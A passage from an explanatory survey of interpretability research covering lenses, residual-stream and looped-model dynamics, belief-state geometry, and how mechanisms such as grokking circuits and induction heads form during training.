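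The difference matters if later layers change how the model encodes its prediction. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, whose scores are the two coordinates of the state. If the state is (1, 0) and the remaining layers always swap the coordinates, the logit lens predicts token 1 but the model outputs token 2. A tuned lens learns the swap and correctly predicts token 2. So a tuned lens shows what one can predict from a layer's state, which may depend on computation the model has not yet done.

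*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example from GPT-Neo, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens gave better predictions, and the features that most influenced them also influenced the model's own output. This overlap is some evidence that the tuned lens reads information the model uses.

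Both lenses rest on the idea of *iterative inference*, in which each layer slightly revises a guess about the next token. They also work on recurrent language models. The Jacobian lens, a 2026 method, uses the average effect that small changes in an intermediate state have on the final layer. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an effect calculated at one state is accurate only near that state, whereas the lens averages over many prompts and positions.

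A lens gives a prediction at each layer but does not show the rule that turns one prediction into the next. If the top-ranked token changes between layers 20 and 21, researchers still have to find out what layer 21 added and which weights produced it.

### The path of the residual stream

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the residual stream through Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. For each of 1,000 text samples, they recorded the stream's 4,096 values at the last token, once before each attention layer and once before each MLP layer, for a total of 64 states per sample. The state moved further per step in later layers, and the increase was steepest in the last third of the model.

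The correlation between each coordinate's value and its value one layer later was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. This surprised the researchers, but the update rule makes it likely, since each layer adds to the existing values. If the added numbers are uncorrelated with the existing ones and have half their standard deviation, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 0.25) ≈ 0.89.

Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change from layer to layer, and counted how many full turns the path made. The average was 10.74, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. They liken these paths to unstable periodic orbits, but I think this reads too much into the plot. Any quantity that keeps rising and falling will circle in such a plot, whereas a periodic orbit needs a rule that would bring the state back to the same point, and Llama's layers do not share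 a rule.

Their perturbation test is better evidence because it changes the state. They found the plane in which the states varied most, laid a grid over it, and moved the state for one sentence to each grid point at a chosen layer. When they moved it at layer 7, 15 or 23, the state tended to go back towards its original path. (The abstract places this effect in the lower layers, but the results place it in the middle.) When they moved it at layer 0, the state often ended up far away. Moving it at layer 31 had even more drastic effects, but that is the last layer, so there was almost no computation left in which the state could recover.

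The middle layers therefore seem to correct some disturbances, but it is less clear how much this matters, because each move also erased everything about the state outside the plane. Fernando and Guitchounts concede that the model may respond differently to subtler changes. They did not identify the weights that pull the state back.

### Tokens as particles

Mathematicians have studied layer order by treating each token's vector as a particle that moves as the layers go by. Yiping Lu and colleagues proposed this in 2019, and Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues later developed a version in which all the particles stay on the surface of a sphere. In its simplest form, every layer has the same weights, there are no MLP layers, and depth is continuous:

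dx_i/dt = P_i(Σ_j a_ij x_j), with a_ij = exp(β x_i · x_j) / Σ_k exp(β x_i · x_k)

Here a_ij is how much token i attends to token j. P_i removes the part of the movement that would take the particle off the sphere. β sets how strongly attention concentrates on similar tokens.

Each particle moves towards a weighted average of all the particles, so they attract one another. For two tokens separated by an angle δ, the rule reduces to

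dδ/dt = −2a sin δ

where a is the attention that each pays to the other. The angle shrinks until the tokens coincide, unless they start exactly opposite each other. At 90° and β = 1, a is 0.27 and the angle closes at about 31° per unit of time. With β = 10, a is only 0.00005, and the tokens hardly move. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that larger groups also gather into clusters under certain conditions, and that several clusters can last for a long time before they merge.

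The model shows what attention tends to do when nothing counteracts it. No later layer can distinguish two tokens at the same point, so a useful network presumably has to keep them apart. The theorems don't explain how a trained network does this, because its weights differ between layers, its MLP layers also move the vectors, and its tokens usually attend only to earlier ones.

### When the same layers repeat

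Since 2025 several groups have released *looped* language models, which run one block of layers several times for each token. Every pass uses the same update rule, h(k+1) = Φ(h(k)), where k is the pass number and h contains the vectors at all positions, so researchers can look for fixed points directly. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) interprets them as the points at which the model has finished reasoning.

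The two small layers from earlier approach a fixed point when they run in a loop, starting from 0. The state after layer 1 is 1, then 1.25, then about 1.31, and approaches 4/3. After layer 2 it is 0.5, then 0.625, then about 0.66, and approaches 2/3. Each layer's output settles, although the state keeps moving between the two values. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that, in general, once the whole block has reached a fixed point, so has every layer in it, and these points can differ from one another.

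Researchers ran four models for 128 passes on school maths questions and measured how quickly each layer approached its final state. Three models settled quickly, and their attention patterns became nearly constant too. The fourth, Ouro 1.4B, kept drifting. It receives the text only at the start, whereas the others receive it again at every pass.

For models that do not rescale the residual stream between layers, Blayney and colleagues explain the difference by writing the update as

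x(k+1) = A x(k) + B e + R

where e is the embedded text and R stands for everything nonlinear. If the text enters only once, A is the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues are 1, so the linear part does nothing to shrink a disturbance. In three trained models that re-read the text, the largest eigenvalue was between 0.45 and 0.52. To test this, they trained small models in which a single number ρ replaced A. With ρ = 0.25, the model remained stable for up to 128 passes, although it had never run more than 16 in training. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond 16 passes.

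This experiment largely explains whether a looped model settles, but the state it settles into depends on R, which contains the attention and MLP layers and therefore the weights that do most of the computation.

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared eight models token by token. They counted a state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first. They also recorded when the model's most likely next token stopped changing, which is easier in a looped model than in an ordinary transformer. Each pass through the loop ends where the output layers begin, so its result can be decoded without adapting a lens.

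| Model | Re-reads the text | Tokens whose state settles | Answer tokens final after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Yes | 98–100% | 33% |
| Parcae, Rec-OLMo | Yes | 98–100% | 76–89% |
| LoopUS | No | 98–100% | 33% |
| Ouro-2.6B | No | 93–96% | 76–89% |
| Ouro-1.4B | No | 10–19% | 76–89% |

LoopUS settles without receiving the text again on each pass because its loop contains a component that smooths the changes. The larger Ouro model also mostly meets the criterion, but small steps do not prove that a fixed point exists. A state that moves by 1/k at pass k keeps slowing down but can still travel any distance. Blayney and colleagues found that even the drifting Ouro model took smaller and smaller steps.

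The last two columns are also evidence against equating settling with the end of reasoning. Ouro-1.4B usually has its answer after one pass, but its state keeps changing. The further changes help at first. The model, which was trained with four passes, was best at predicting the next token of a prompt after three or four. By the sixth pass, its accuracy had fallen from 0.605 to 0.580.

Harder problems also do not make the loops change their most likely token much more often. Between the easiest and hardest levels of a set of maths problems, the average number of changes differed by less than 0.08. Huginn was an exception on arithmetic, where it made more changes when the numbers had more digits. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), who built Huginn, stopped it whenever two successive predictions were nearly the same. It then took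 3.5 more passes on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. The number of passes a loop needs may therefore depend more on the kind of text than on its difficulty.

Looping also makes layer order and token order partly interchangeable. All passes compute keys and values with the same matrices, so a token on its twentieth pass can attend to an earlier token that stopped after five. Geiping and colleagues also started each token from the previous token's final state, as in a recurrent network, instead of from random numbers. This saved one or two passes.

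### Do some states go round in circles?

In Huginn, Geiping and colleagues saw some states that never seemed to settle. The state for the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette orbited. The state for the token "wrong" moved steadily in one direction, a pattern they call a "slider". The same patterns appeared from different random starting states. Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits might help with arithmetic, and that the model could use a slider to count passes.

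Blayney and colleagues then checked how common this is across a whole test set of maths questions. Only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point, rising to 0.14% with the long system prompt from the original orbit experiments. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds for these figures by eye, but non-settling tokens remained rare with other thresholds.

Even a clear orbit may have no function. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) raises the possibility that it is only a disturbance that dies out slowly. A pair of complex eigenvalues with magnitude just below 1 makes the state spiral inwards so slowly that its path would look like an orbit over a few dozen passes.

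Looped networks can also differ in how they lose a fixed point. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) reports two ways this happens in networks with the same architecture but different initial weights. In some, the fixed point disappears and leaves behind a region where the state moves slowly, like the ghosts that Sussillo and Barak described. In others, the magnitude of a pair of complex eigenvalues grows past 1, and the state begins to circle. The amount of rotation at rest did not separate the two groups, so telling them apart requires following the eigenvalues as conditions change.

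### Beliefs about a hidden source

An advantage of studying token order is that one can work out what an ideal predictor would need to remember. Suppose a *hidden Markov source* produces the text. The source is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and either moves to another state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A reader who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities is called a *belief state*.

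For each token z, a matrix T(z) gives the probability, from each state i, that the source emits z and moves to state j. If the belief is a row of probabilities η, Bayes' rule gives the next belief:

η′ = η T(z) / (η T(z) **1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing z.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a source called Mess3, which has three states and emits the tokens A, B and C. Each state favours a different token. At each step, the source stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the token its current state favours with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. Each entry of T(z) is the probability of a transition multiplied by the probability of then emitting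 z. In T(A), the entry for staying in the state that favours A is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, and the entry for moving into it from either of the others is 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425. This column adds up to 0.85, and each of the other two adds up to 0.075.

Suppose the reader starts with no information, so that η = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and then sees an A. Multiplying η by T(A) adds up each column and divides by three, which gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). These numbers add up to 1/3, the probability of an A. Dividing them by that probability gives the new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, the same calculation with T(B) gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If B had come first and A second, the result would have been (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so the order of the tokens matters.

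The belief has a closed update rule, because its next value depends only on its present value and the token. Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs produced by all possible Mess3 texts form a fractal pattern inside the triangle.

### Finding the triangle

Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token in Mess3 texts, giving it only the tokens. They used linear regression to look for a map from the final residual stream to the correct beliefs, and found a plane in which the network's states formed the predicted fractal.

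A regression on 64 dimensions might find such a pattern by accident, so they ran several controls. The pattern appeared gradually during training. It was still there when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong text, the regression mapped every state to the middle of the triangle.

In Mess3, different beliefs usually lead to different predictions for the next token, so the plane might have contained only those predictions. A second source, with five hidden states, can rule this out because many of its 36 possible beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token but to different predictions later on. The distances between the network's states matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). For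 this source, no single layer contained the whole belief, which appeared only when the researchers combined the residual stream from all the layers.

This explains a sequence of activation states without matching any unit to a hidden state of the source. Each hidden state's probability corresponds to a weighted sum over all 64 coordinates. When B follows A, the belief moves from near one corner of the triangle towards another. Many coordinates can change at once, and none of these changes has to mean anything alone. Someone who knows the source can still calculate roughly where in the plane the state will be after the next token.

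But the regression shows only that the belief is present. Shai, Marzen and colleagues did not test whether the network has a circuit that performs Bayesian updates. The network can't use a separate layer for each token's update, because it had four layers and its texts were up to ten tokens long. At each position, it has to build the belief anew from stored keys and values. A closed rule can therefore describe the sequence of states correctly even though the network does not apply it from one token to the next.

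### How attention approximates the update

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked for the computation in the weights of one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. An attention head adds up separate contributions from earlier tokens, so it can't take account of how they combine. They proposed that it computes the best belief available under this restriction:

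belief after attention = π + Σ_s ζ^(t−s) (b(z_s) − π)

Here π is the belief before any tokens, b(z) is the belief after seeing only the token z, and s runs over the positions up to t. Each token shifts the belief in its own direction, and that shift is multiplied by ζ with every further token. ζ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities between hidden states. In the worked example, it equals the probability of staying in a state minus the probability of moving to one particular other state, which is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85.

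Their trained models matched this closely in several ways. Attention fell off exponentially at the predicted rate, almost regardless of the tokens in the text. The vectors the head added pointed in three directions, one for each token. The match was best for sources in which a state's most likely token was neither too weak nor too strong a clue.

The theory also predicted that a single attention head would fail on some sources. If the source changes state often enough, ζ becomes negative and the pushes alternate in sign, which one head can't produce because attention weights can't be negative. Models with one head did represent the beliefs incompletely on such sources, and they made worse predictions. With a second head, which contributed vectors in the opposite direction, models learned the predicted solution.

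Adding separate pushes is only an approximation. For A followed by B in the worked example, the formula gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), which includes a negative "probability". The correct belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). In the trained models, the MLP layer turns the approximate pattern into the correct one, which Piotrowski and colleagues describe as a smooth, nonlinear warping. They explain the attention half of the update in some detail, but for the MLP half they know only the input and the output, not how the weights turn one into the other.

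### Several hidden variables at once

A model reading real text must track many things, such as the topic and the speaker, and a joint belief over all their combinations soon becomes too large for the residual stream. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent sources, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10 and lose no information if the sources are independent. The transformer used about 10 dimensions, with each belief in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. Larger models, which had room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

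Separate beliefs are a form of decomposition because each has its own closed update rule. But the division comes from the structure of the text and may be less neat in practice. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) found that, in models trained on ordinary text, the subspaces for different variables could overlap and share information.

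### Belief states in ordinary language models

Nobody can write down the hidden source of English, so researchers have looked for beliefs in real language models indirectly. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers and studied its beliefs about their average and spread. The model's states for different averages lay along a curve. When the average jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predictions soon centred on the new average, but they also became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The state therefore did not simply slide along the curve from one average to the other.

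The curve also matters for interventions. When Sarfati and colleagues moved a state in a straight line from 300 towards 700, it left the curve. Halfway along, the predictions had the right average but far too much spread. Moving the state along the curve kept the spread closer to correct.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, put a known hidden variable into ordinary-looking text. One language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activity in one of eight directions, which changed over time according to a Markov chain arranged in a ring. A second model was trained only on this text, and a linear map could partly recover its estimate of the current direction (R² = 0.49). A control model, trained on text for which the direction changed at random among the eight, reached 0.41, so most of the fit does not depend on the ring structure. The two models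 did equally well on text from before the first change of direction, where the ring structure is no help. This suggests that the remaining 0.08 comes from the rule for how the hidden variable changes.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for unknown hidden variables in Google's Gemma-2-9B. The method groups latents that write in similar directions and checks whether their combined activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Because several unrelated latents could also produce such a shape, Levinson tested whether the position within it predicted the next token better than the best single latent did. It did for five of 13 candidate groups in at least one version of the test. In a second test, which pushed the state towards a chosen corner, control groups of random latents often did as well as the candidates. Only one group did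 well on both tests, and it seemed to distinguish first, second and third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

### Features that follow the order of a text

Levinson's search starts from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which treats every token's state as a separate example, so the order of the training states doesn't affect what it learns. Some newer methods use the order, because a text's topic changes more slowly than its words. In 2025 Usha Bhalla and colleagues introduced *temporal sparse autoencoders*, whose loss is lower when some of the latents are similarly active on neighbouring tokens. These latents tend to represent what a passage is about, while the rest tend to represent grammar and individual words.

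*Temporal feature analysis*, which Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues also proposed in 2025, divides each state into a part predictable from earlier states and a part that is new. In the Mess3 example, for instance, the belief after an A is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Before seeing the next token, a reader who knows the source expects the next belief to be (0.77, 0.11, 0.11) on average, because the source may change state. If the token is B, the actual belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), and the new part is the difference, (−0.42, 0.48, −0.06).

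This division is closer to an update rule than a list of active latents is, because it separates what the state carries over from what the latest token adds. But researchers fit the predictable part to recorded states, so it could be accurate even if the transformer computes its states in some other way. Learning how the weights produce either part would still require tracing that part through the attention and MLP layers, as Piotrowski and colleagues did for a single layer of attention.

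## How mechanisms form during training

The explanations so far have taken a network's trained weights as given, but one can also ask how training produced them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes these two kinds of causal explanation using questions about memory. "How do human beings encode episodic memories?" calls for a *constitutive* explanation, which describes the parts of a system and how they work together to give it an ability. "How do children develop the capacity for episodic recall?" calls for an *etiological* explanation, which describes the past events that brought the ability about.

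The training rule belongs in the etiological explanation, which covers how a network came to have its mechanism. A trained network's weights stay fixed while it answers a question, so gradient descent plays no part in producing the answer. A copy of the weights on another computer works exactly as the original does, even though the copy was never trained. But a network's training history can be evidence about its mechanism, and it may explain why many networks end up with similar mechanisms.

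### Two weights that learn a number

The smallest useful example has one input x, one hidden unit and one output, with no nonlinear function. The first weight, a, multiplies the input, and the second, b, multiplies the result, so the output is abx. Suppose that the correct output is sx for some target s, and that x² averages 1. Half the mean squared error is then ½(s − ab)², and gradient descent with very small steps gives

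da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight's rate of change contains the other weight as a factor, so both learn slowly when both are close to zero. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product u = ab changes at the rate

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, derived this equation and solved it. The time it takes to get from u₀ to u is

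t = (1/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

At the halfway point, u = s/2 and the formula reduces to t = (1/(2s)) ln(s/u₀ − 1). With u₀ = 0.01, the network reaches half of a target of s = 3 at t = ln(299)/6 ≈ 0.95, and half of a target of s = 1 at t = ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.30.

| Time | Product when the target is 3 | Product when the target is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.06 |
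| 1.5 | 2.89 | 0.17 |
| 2.3 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.97 |

A network that contains both pairs of weights therefore learns in two steps, first the large target and then the small one. A smaller starting value makes the steps sharper because it delays each rise without lengthening it. From u₀ = 0.000001, the network reaches half of the large target at time 2.5 and half of the small one at time 6.9, both approximate, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes only 0.73 for the large target and 2.20 for the small one.

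The steps occur because two weights multiply each other. A network with a single weight w can compute the same functions, but its update rule is dw/dt = s − w, and it reaches half of either target at about t = 0.69. Nobody could tell from the finished networks' answers which of them had learned in steps.

Saxe and colleagues showed that larger linear networks can behave like many such pairs side by side. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into *modes*, each of which links one pattern over the inputs to one pattern over the outputs with strength s. Under the right starting conditions, each mode follows the equation above, so the network learns stronger modes sooner. In one test, the training data described 32 items by 1,000 properties each, generated from a branching tree like a classification of species. The equation roughly predicted when a linear network starting from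 small random weights would learn each mode, and it did the same for a nonlinear network. According to *Neural networks* (2023), a later analysis found that linear networks reproduce several features of how children's concepts develop, including the way broad categories divide into finer ones.

Several of the assumptions do not hold for a language model. Its layers are nonlinear, its inputs are correlated, and its modes do not start out perpendicular. Saxe and colleagues found that randomly initialized modes compete at first, which delays learning. They warned that the agreement with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

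The choice of optimiser also affects the learning order. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. In the extreme case, every weight would move at the same speed however large its gradient was. Both weights start at 0.1 and must reach 0.71 to produce half of the small target, but 1.22 to produce half of the large one, so the network would learn the small target first. The equation therefore explains well why learning can happen in steps, but it does not establish the order of the steps in a network that breaks its assumptions.

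### Networks that generalise late

The best-studied example of how a mechanism forms is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on tasks of this kind first learned their training examples perfectly while failing on new ones. After a long period in which nothing seemed to change, the transformers began to get the new ones right too. Power and colleagues called this *grokking*. Some researchers suspected that grokking was specific to transformers until others found it in simpler networks, according to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025).

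Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP units to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The network soon got all of these pairs right, but took about 10,000 epochs to reach nearly 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs.

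The network places each number on a circle and adds angles, much as a clock does. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 8 + 6 becomes 240° + 180° = 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network does this in three steps:

1. It turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w is a whole number of turns divided by 113.
2. It multiplies these together to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
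3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder.

As in the model that counted characters, one circle separates neighbouring numbers poorly. On the clock, the correct answer, 2, has a score of 1, but the hours 1 and 3 both have a score of 0.87. A second circle, on which each hour is 150°, gives the correct answer a score of 1 and its neighbours a score of −0.87. The two scores add up to 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other hour. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five circles, with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns.

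They tested this account by changing the network's activations. A formula with a single frequency described 433 of the 512 units well, and replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Ten directions in the space of MLP activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, contained nearly all the useful information. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing them made the network perform worse than random guessing.

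### What changes before test accuracy does

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them earlier in training. They defined two *progress measures*, quantities that change smoothly as a mechanism forms. *Restricted loss* is the loss computed from only the parts of the output at the five frequencies. It falls as the circles become able to do the task alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers, which are spread over many frequencies, and rises when the network comes to depend on the circles.

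| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network thus built most of its general method while its performance on new pairs stayed poor. Memorised pairs still contributed to its answers, although they are useless for new pairs. Gradual changes can produce a sudden improvement. Suppose the circles give the correct answer a score that rises steadily from 0 to 10, while the memorised part gives some wrong answer a score that falls steadily from 10 to 0. The network's choice switches from wrong to right at the midpoint, although neither score jumps.

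Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The circles work with smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so once both fit the training data, weight decay favours the circles. In their experiments, networks grokked this task only with weight decay or another form of regularisation, and took much longer when weight decay was weaker. With enough training data, the networks generalised without a delay.

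Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that both progress measures depend on frequencies known only after training has finished, and that neither measure predicts when the sudden improvement will come.

### Clocks and pizzas

Later work showed that some networks trained on this task don't add angles this way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. The kind with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the Clock. The kind with constant attention, which makes it harder to multiply numbers, used a method they call the Pizza.

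A Pizza network takes the average of the two points on the circle. For 8 and 6 on the 12-hour clock, the average lies at 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420°, the same direction as before. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the average is near. But the average of two opposite points is the centre itself. On the clock, 8 + 2 and 9 + 3 both end up there although their sums differ. The scores should therefore be lower the further apart the two numbers are on the circle:

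score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

This formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores for each of three circles in the second network, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Using several circles also compensated for the weakness. The network got 32.8% of pairs right with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks on modular addition, varying their width and the strength of their attention. As these settings changed, the method the networks learned switched abruptly between two algorithms, called Clock and Pizza. Some networks used both at once.

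McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and Pizza methods are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates that are close together on that frequency's circle, and the answer is the candidate that appears in every set. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a deep network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the results of experiments with Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs matched this prediction.

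This does not refute the earlier distinction. Both kinds of network combine evidence from several circles, but they obtain it differently, and that difference shows up in their scores for opposite points. Whether they have the same mechanism depends on how detailed an explanation needs to be.

### Why circles, and why these circles

The fact that circles can solve the task does not explain why gradient descent finds them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "forward" question, and calls what a trained network does the "reverse" question. The paper starts from the statistics of the training examples. If a goes up by one, the correct answer for every b moves along by one. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, so waves are the eigenvectors of these shifts. In a two-layer network with small initial weights, each frequency within each unit therefore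 grows almost independently of the others.

In every unit, a given frequency has three components, one in the weights from each input and one in the weights to the output. Each component grows in proportion to the product of the other two, and weight decay shrinks all three. If they have the same size x and their phases agree, the rule becomes

dx/dt = Cx² − λx

where λ is the strength of weight decay and C is the same for all frequencies. Without weight decay, a component that starts at 0.010 reaches 0.05 at t = 80 (with C = 1). One that starts at 0.012 reaches 0.30, so a lead of 20% has become sixfold. With λ = 0.011 the first would shrink and the second would still grow. (The rule holds only while the weights are small.)

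In the two-weight example, the data made one target stronger, and the network learned that one first. In modular addition, no frequency is stronger than another, so the random initial weights determine which frequency each unit learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for individual units. Each unit learns the frequency with the largest initial components and the best initial agreement between their phases. In the paper's experiments with addition modulo 23, each of 512 units ended up with one frequency, and together the units covered all 11 possible ones.

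He and colleagues also calculated the output of such a population when the units' phases are evenly spread and each unit squares its input. Up to a constant factor, each answer scores −1, plus 23/2 if it is correct and 23/4 if it is twice either input. For 3 + 5, the answer 8 scores 10.5, 6 and 10 score 4.75, and every other answer scores −1, so the theory predicts that the network comes closest to mistakenly answering 6 or 10.

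In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, 10% of the training examples had random labels, and weight decay determined what the network learned. Without weight decay, the network memorised all its training examples, including the randomly labelled ones, and got no new pairs right. With weight decay of 0.0001, it memorised the random labels but also solved new pairs almost perfectly. At 0.0005 it solved new pairs and forgot the random labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. Wang and colleagues also used the theory to predict which frequencies would appear in networks trained on another operation, XOR, and then observed those frequencies.

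Together these results explain quite fully why a given unit in a small two-layer network has its frequency. They do not yet explain this for the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, which has attention and learned embeddings. In that transformer the weights shrank while the circuit formed, whereas He and colleagues found that the weights kept growing until well after their network had begun to generalise. Both groups still conclude that weight decay removes what the general solution does not need.

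### Induction heads

Language models learn under very different conditions from these small networks, which see the same few thousand examples repeatedly. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown the numbers from grokking experiments apply to large-scale training. But the formation of one mechanism in language models is similarly well documented.

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains A B C and later A B, the head predicts C. It usually works with a head in an earlier layer that records the previous token at each position. The induction head then attends to a position whose previous token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. Completing "Aunt" with "Sally" in the earlier example is the same kind of task.

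In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues measured when models acquire this ability. Their *in-context learning score* is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. If the losses are 2.2 and 2.6, the score is −0.4, which means the model predicts better when it has more text to draw on. The score improved sharply between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same short period. The overall training loss showed only a small bump.

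Removing an induction head from the finished model can show that the model needs it now, which is a constitutive claim. The etiological claim is that the formation of induction heads caused the sharp improvement during training, and the two happening together is not enough to establish it. To test this claim, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each position's key also included information about the previous token, and an induction head no longer needed an earlier layer to supply it. One-layer models, which otherwise never showed the sharp improvement, now did, and deeper models showed it earlier. This is good evidence for the etiological claim, because changing when the heads could form also changed when the improvement happened.

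The heads can change gradually even when the score changes sharply. Singh and colleagues found in controlled experiments in 2024 that many heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced the abrupt improvement. The choice of measure can also make progress look sudden. If a model must get 20 tokens right in a row, raising its accuracy on each token from 80% to 95% raises its success rate from about 1% to 36%. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some apparent jumps but not all, since others also appear in smooth measures and in the models' internal activity.

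### The same algorithm in different parts

An explanation that is true of one checkpoint may be false of a later one. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm itself persists. When this happens, a list of the heads responsible becomes out of date, although a description of the algorithm's steps remains correct.

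The two-weight network suggests how this can happen. Suppose two heads each contribute the product of two weights, and the products must add up to 3. At first, head 1 contributes 3 and head 2 contributes nothing. If head 1's product falls to 2 while head 2's rises to 1, the total is still 3. If the two weights within each head are equal, the sum of all the squared weights also stays at 6. The move then changes neither the loss nor the weight decay penalty, so small random effects in training could shift the whole contribution from one head to the other.

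Some changes during training alter the algorithm itself. Barez and colleagues also describe a study by Yin and Steinhardt in which some induction heads later turned into *function vector heads*, which eventually matter most when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. In some synthetic tasks, a model loses its ability to learn from the prompt while its training loss is still falling, because it comes to rely on information stored in its weights.

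Features raise a further problem, since the directions in state space that represent them can turn during training. A sparse autoencoder trained at one checkpoint therefore works less well at another, and nothing guarantees that latent 500 in one dictionary corresponds to latent 500 in the next. A *checkpoint crosscoder* addresses this by learning one list of latents for several checkpoints at once:

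f = σ(Σ_c W_enc(c) x(c) + b)

x̂(c) = W_dec(c) f + b_dec(c)

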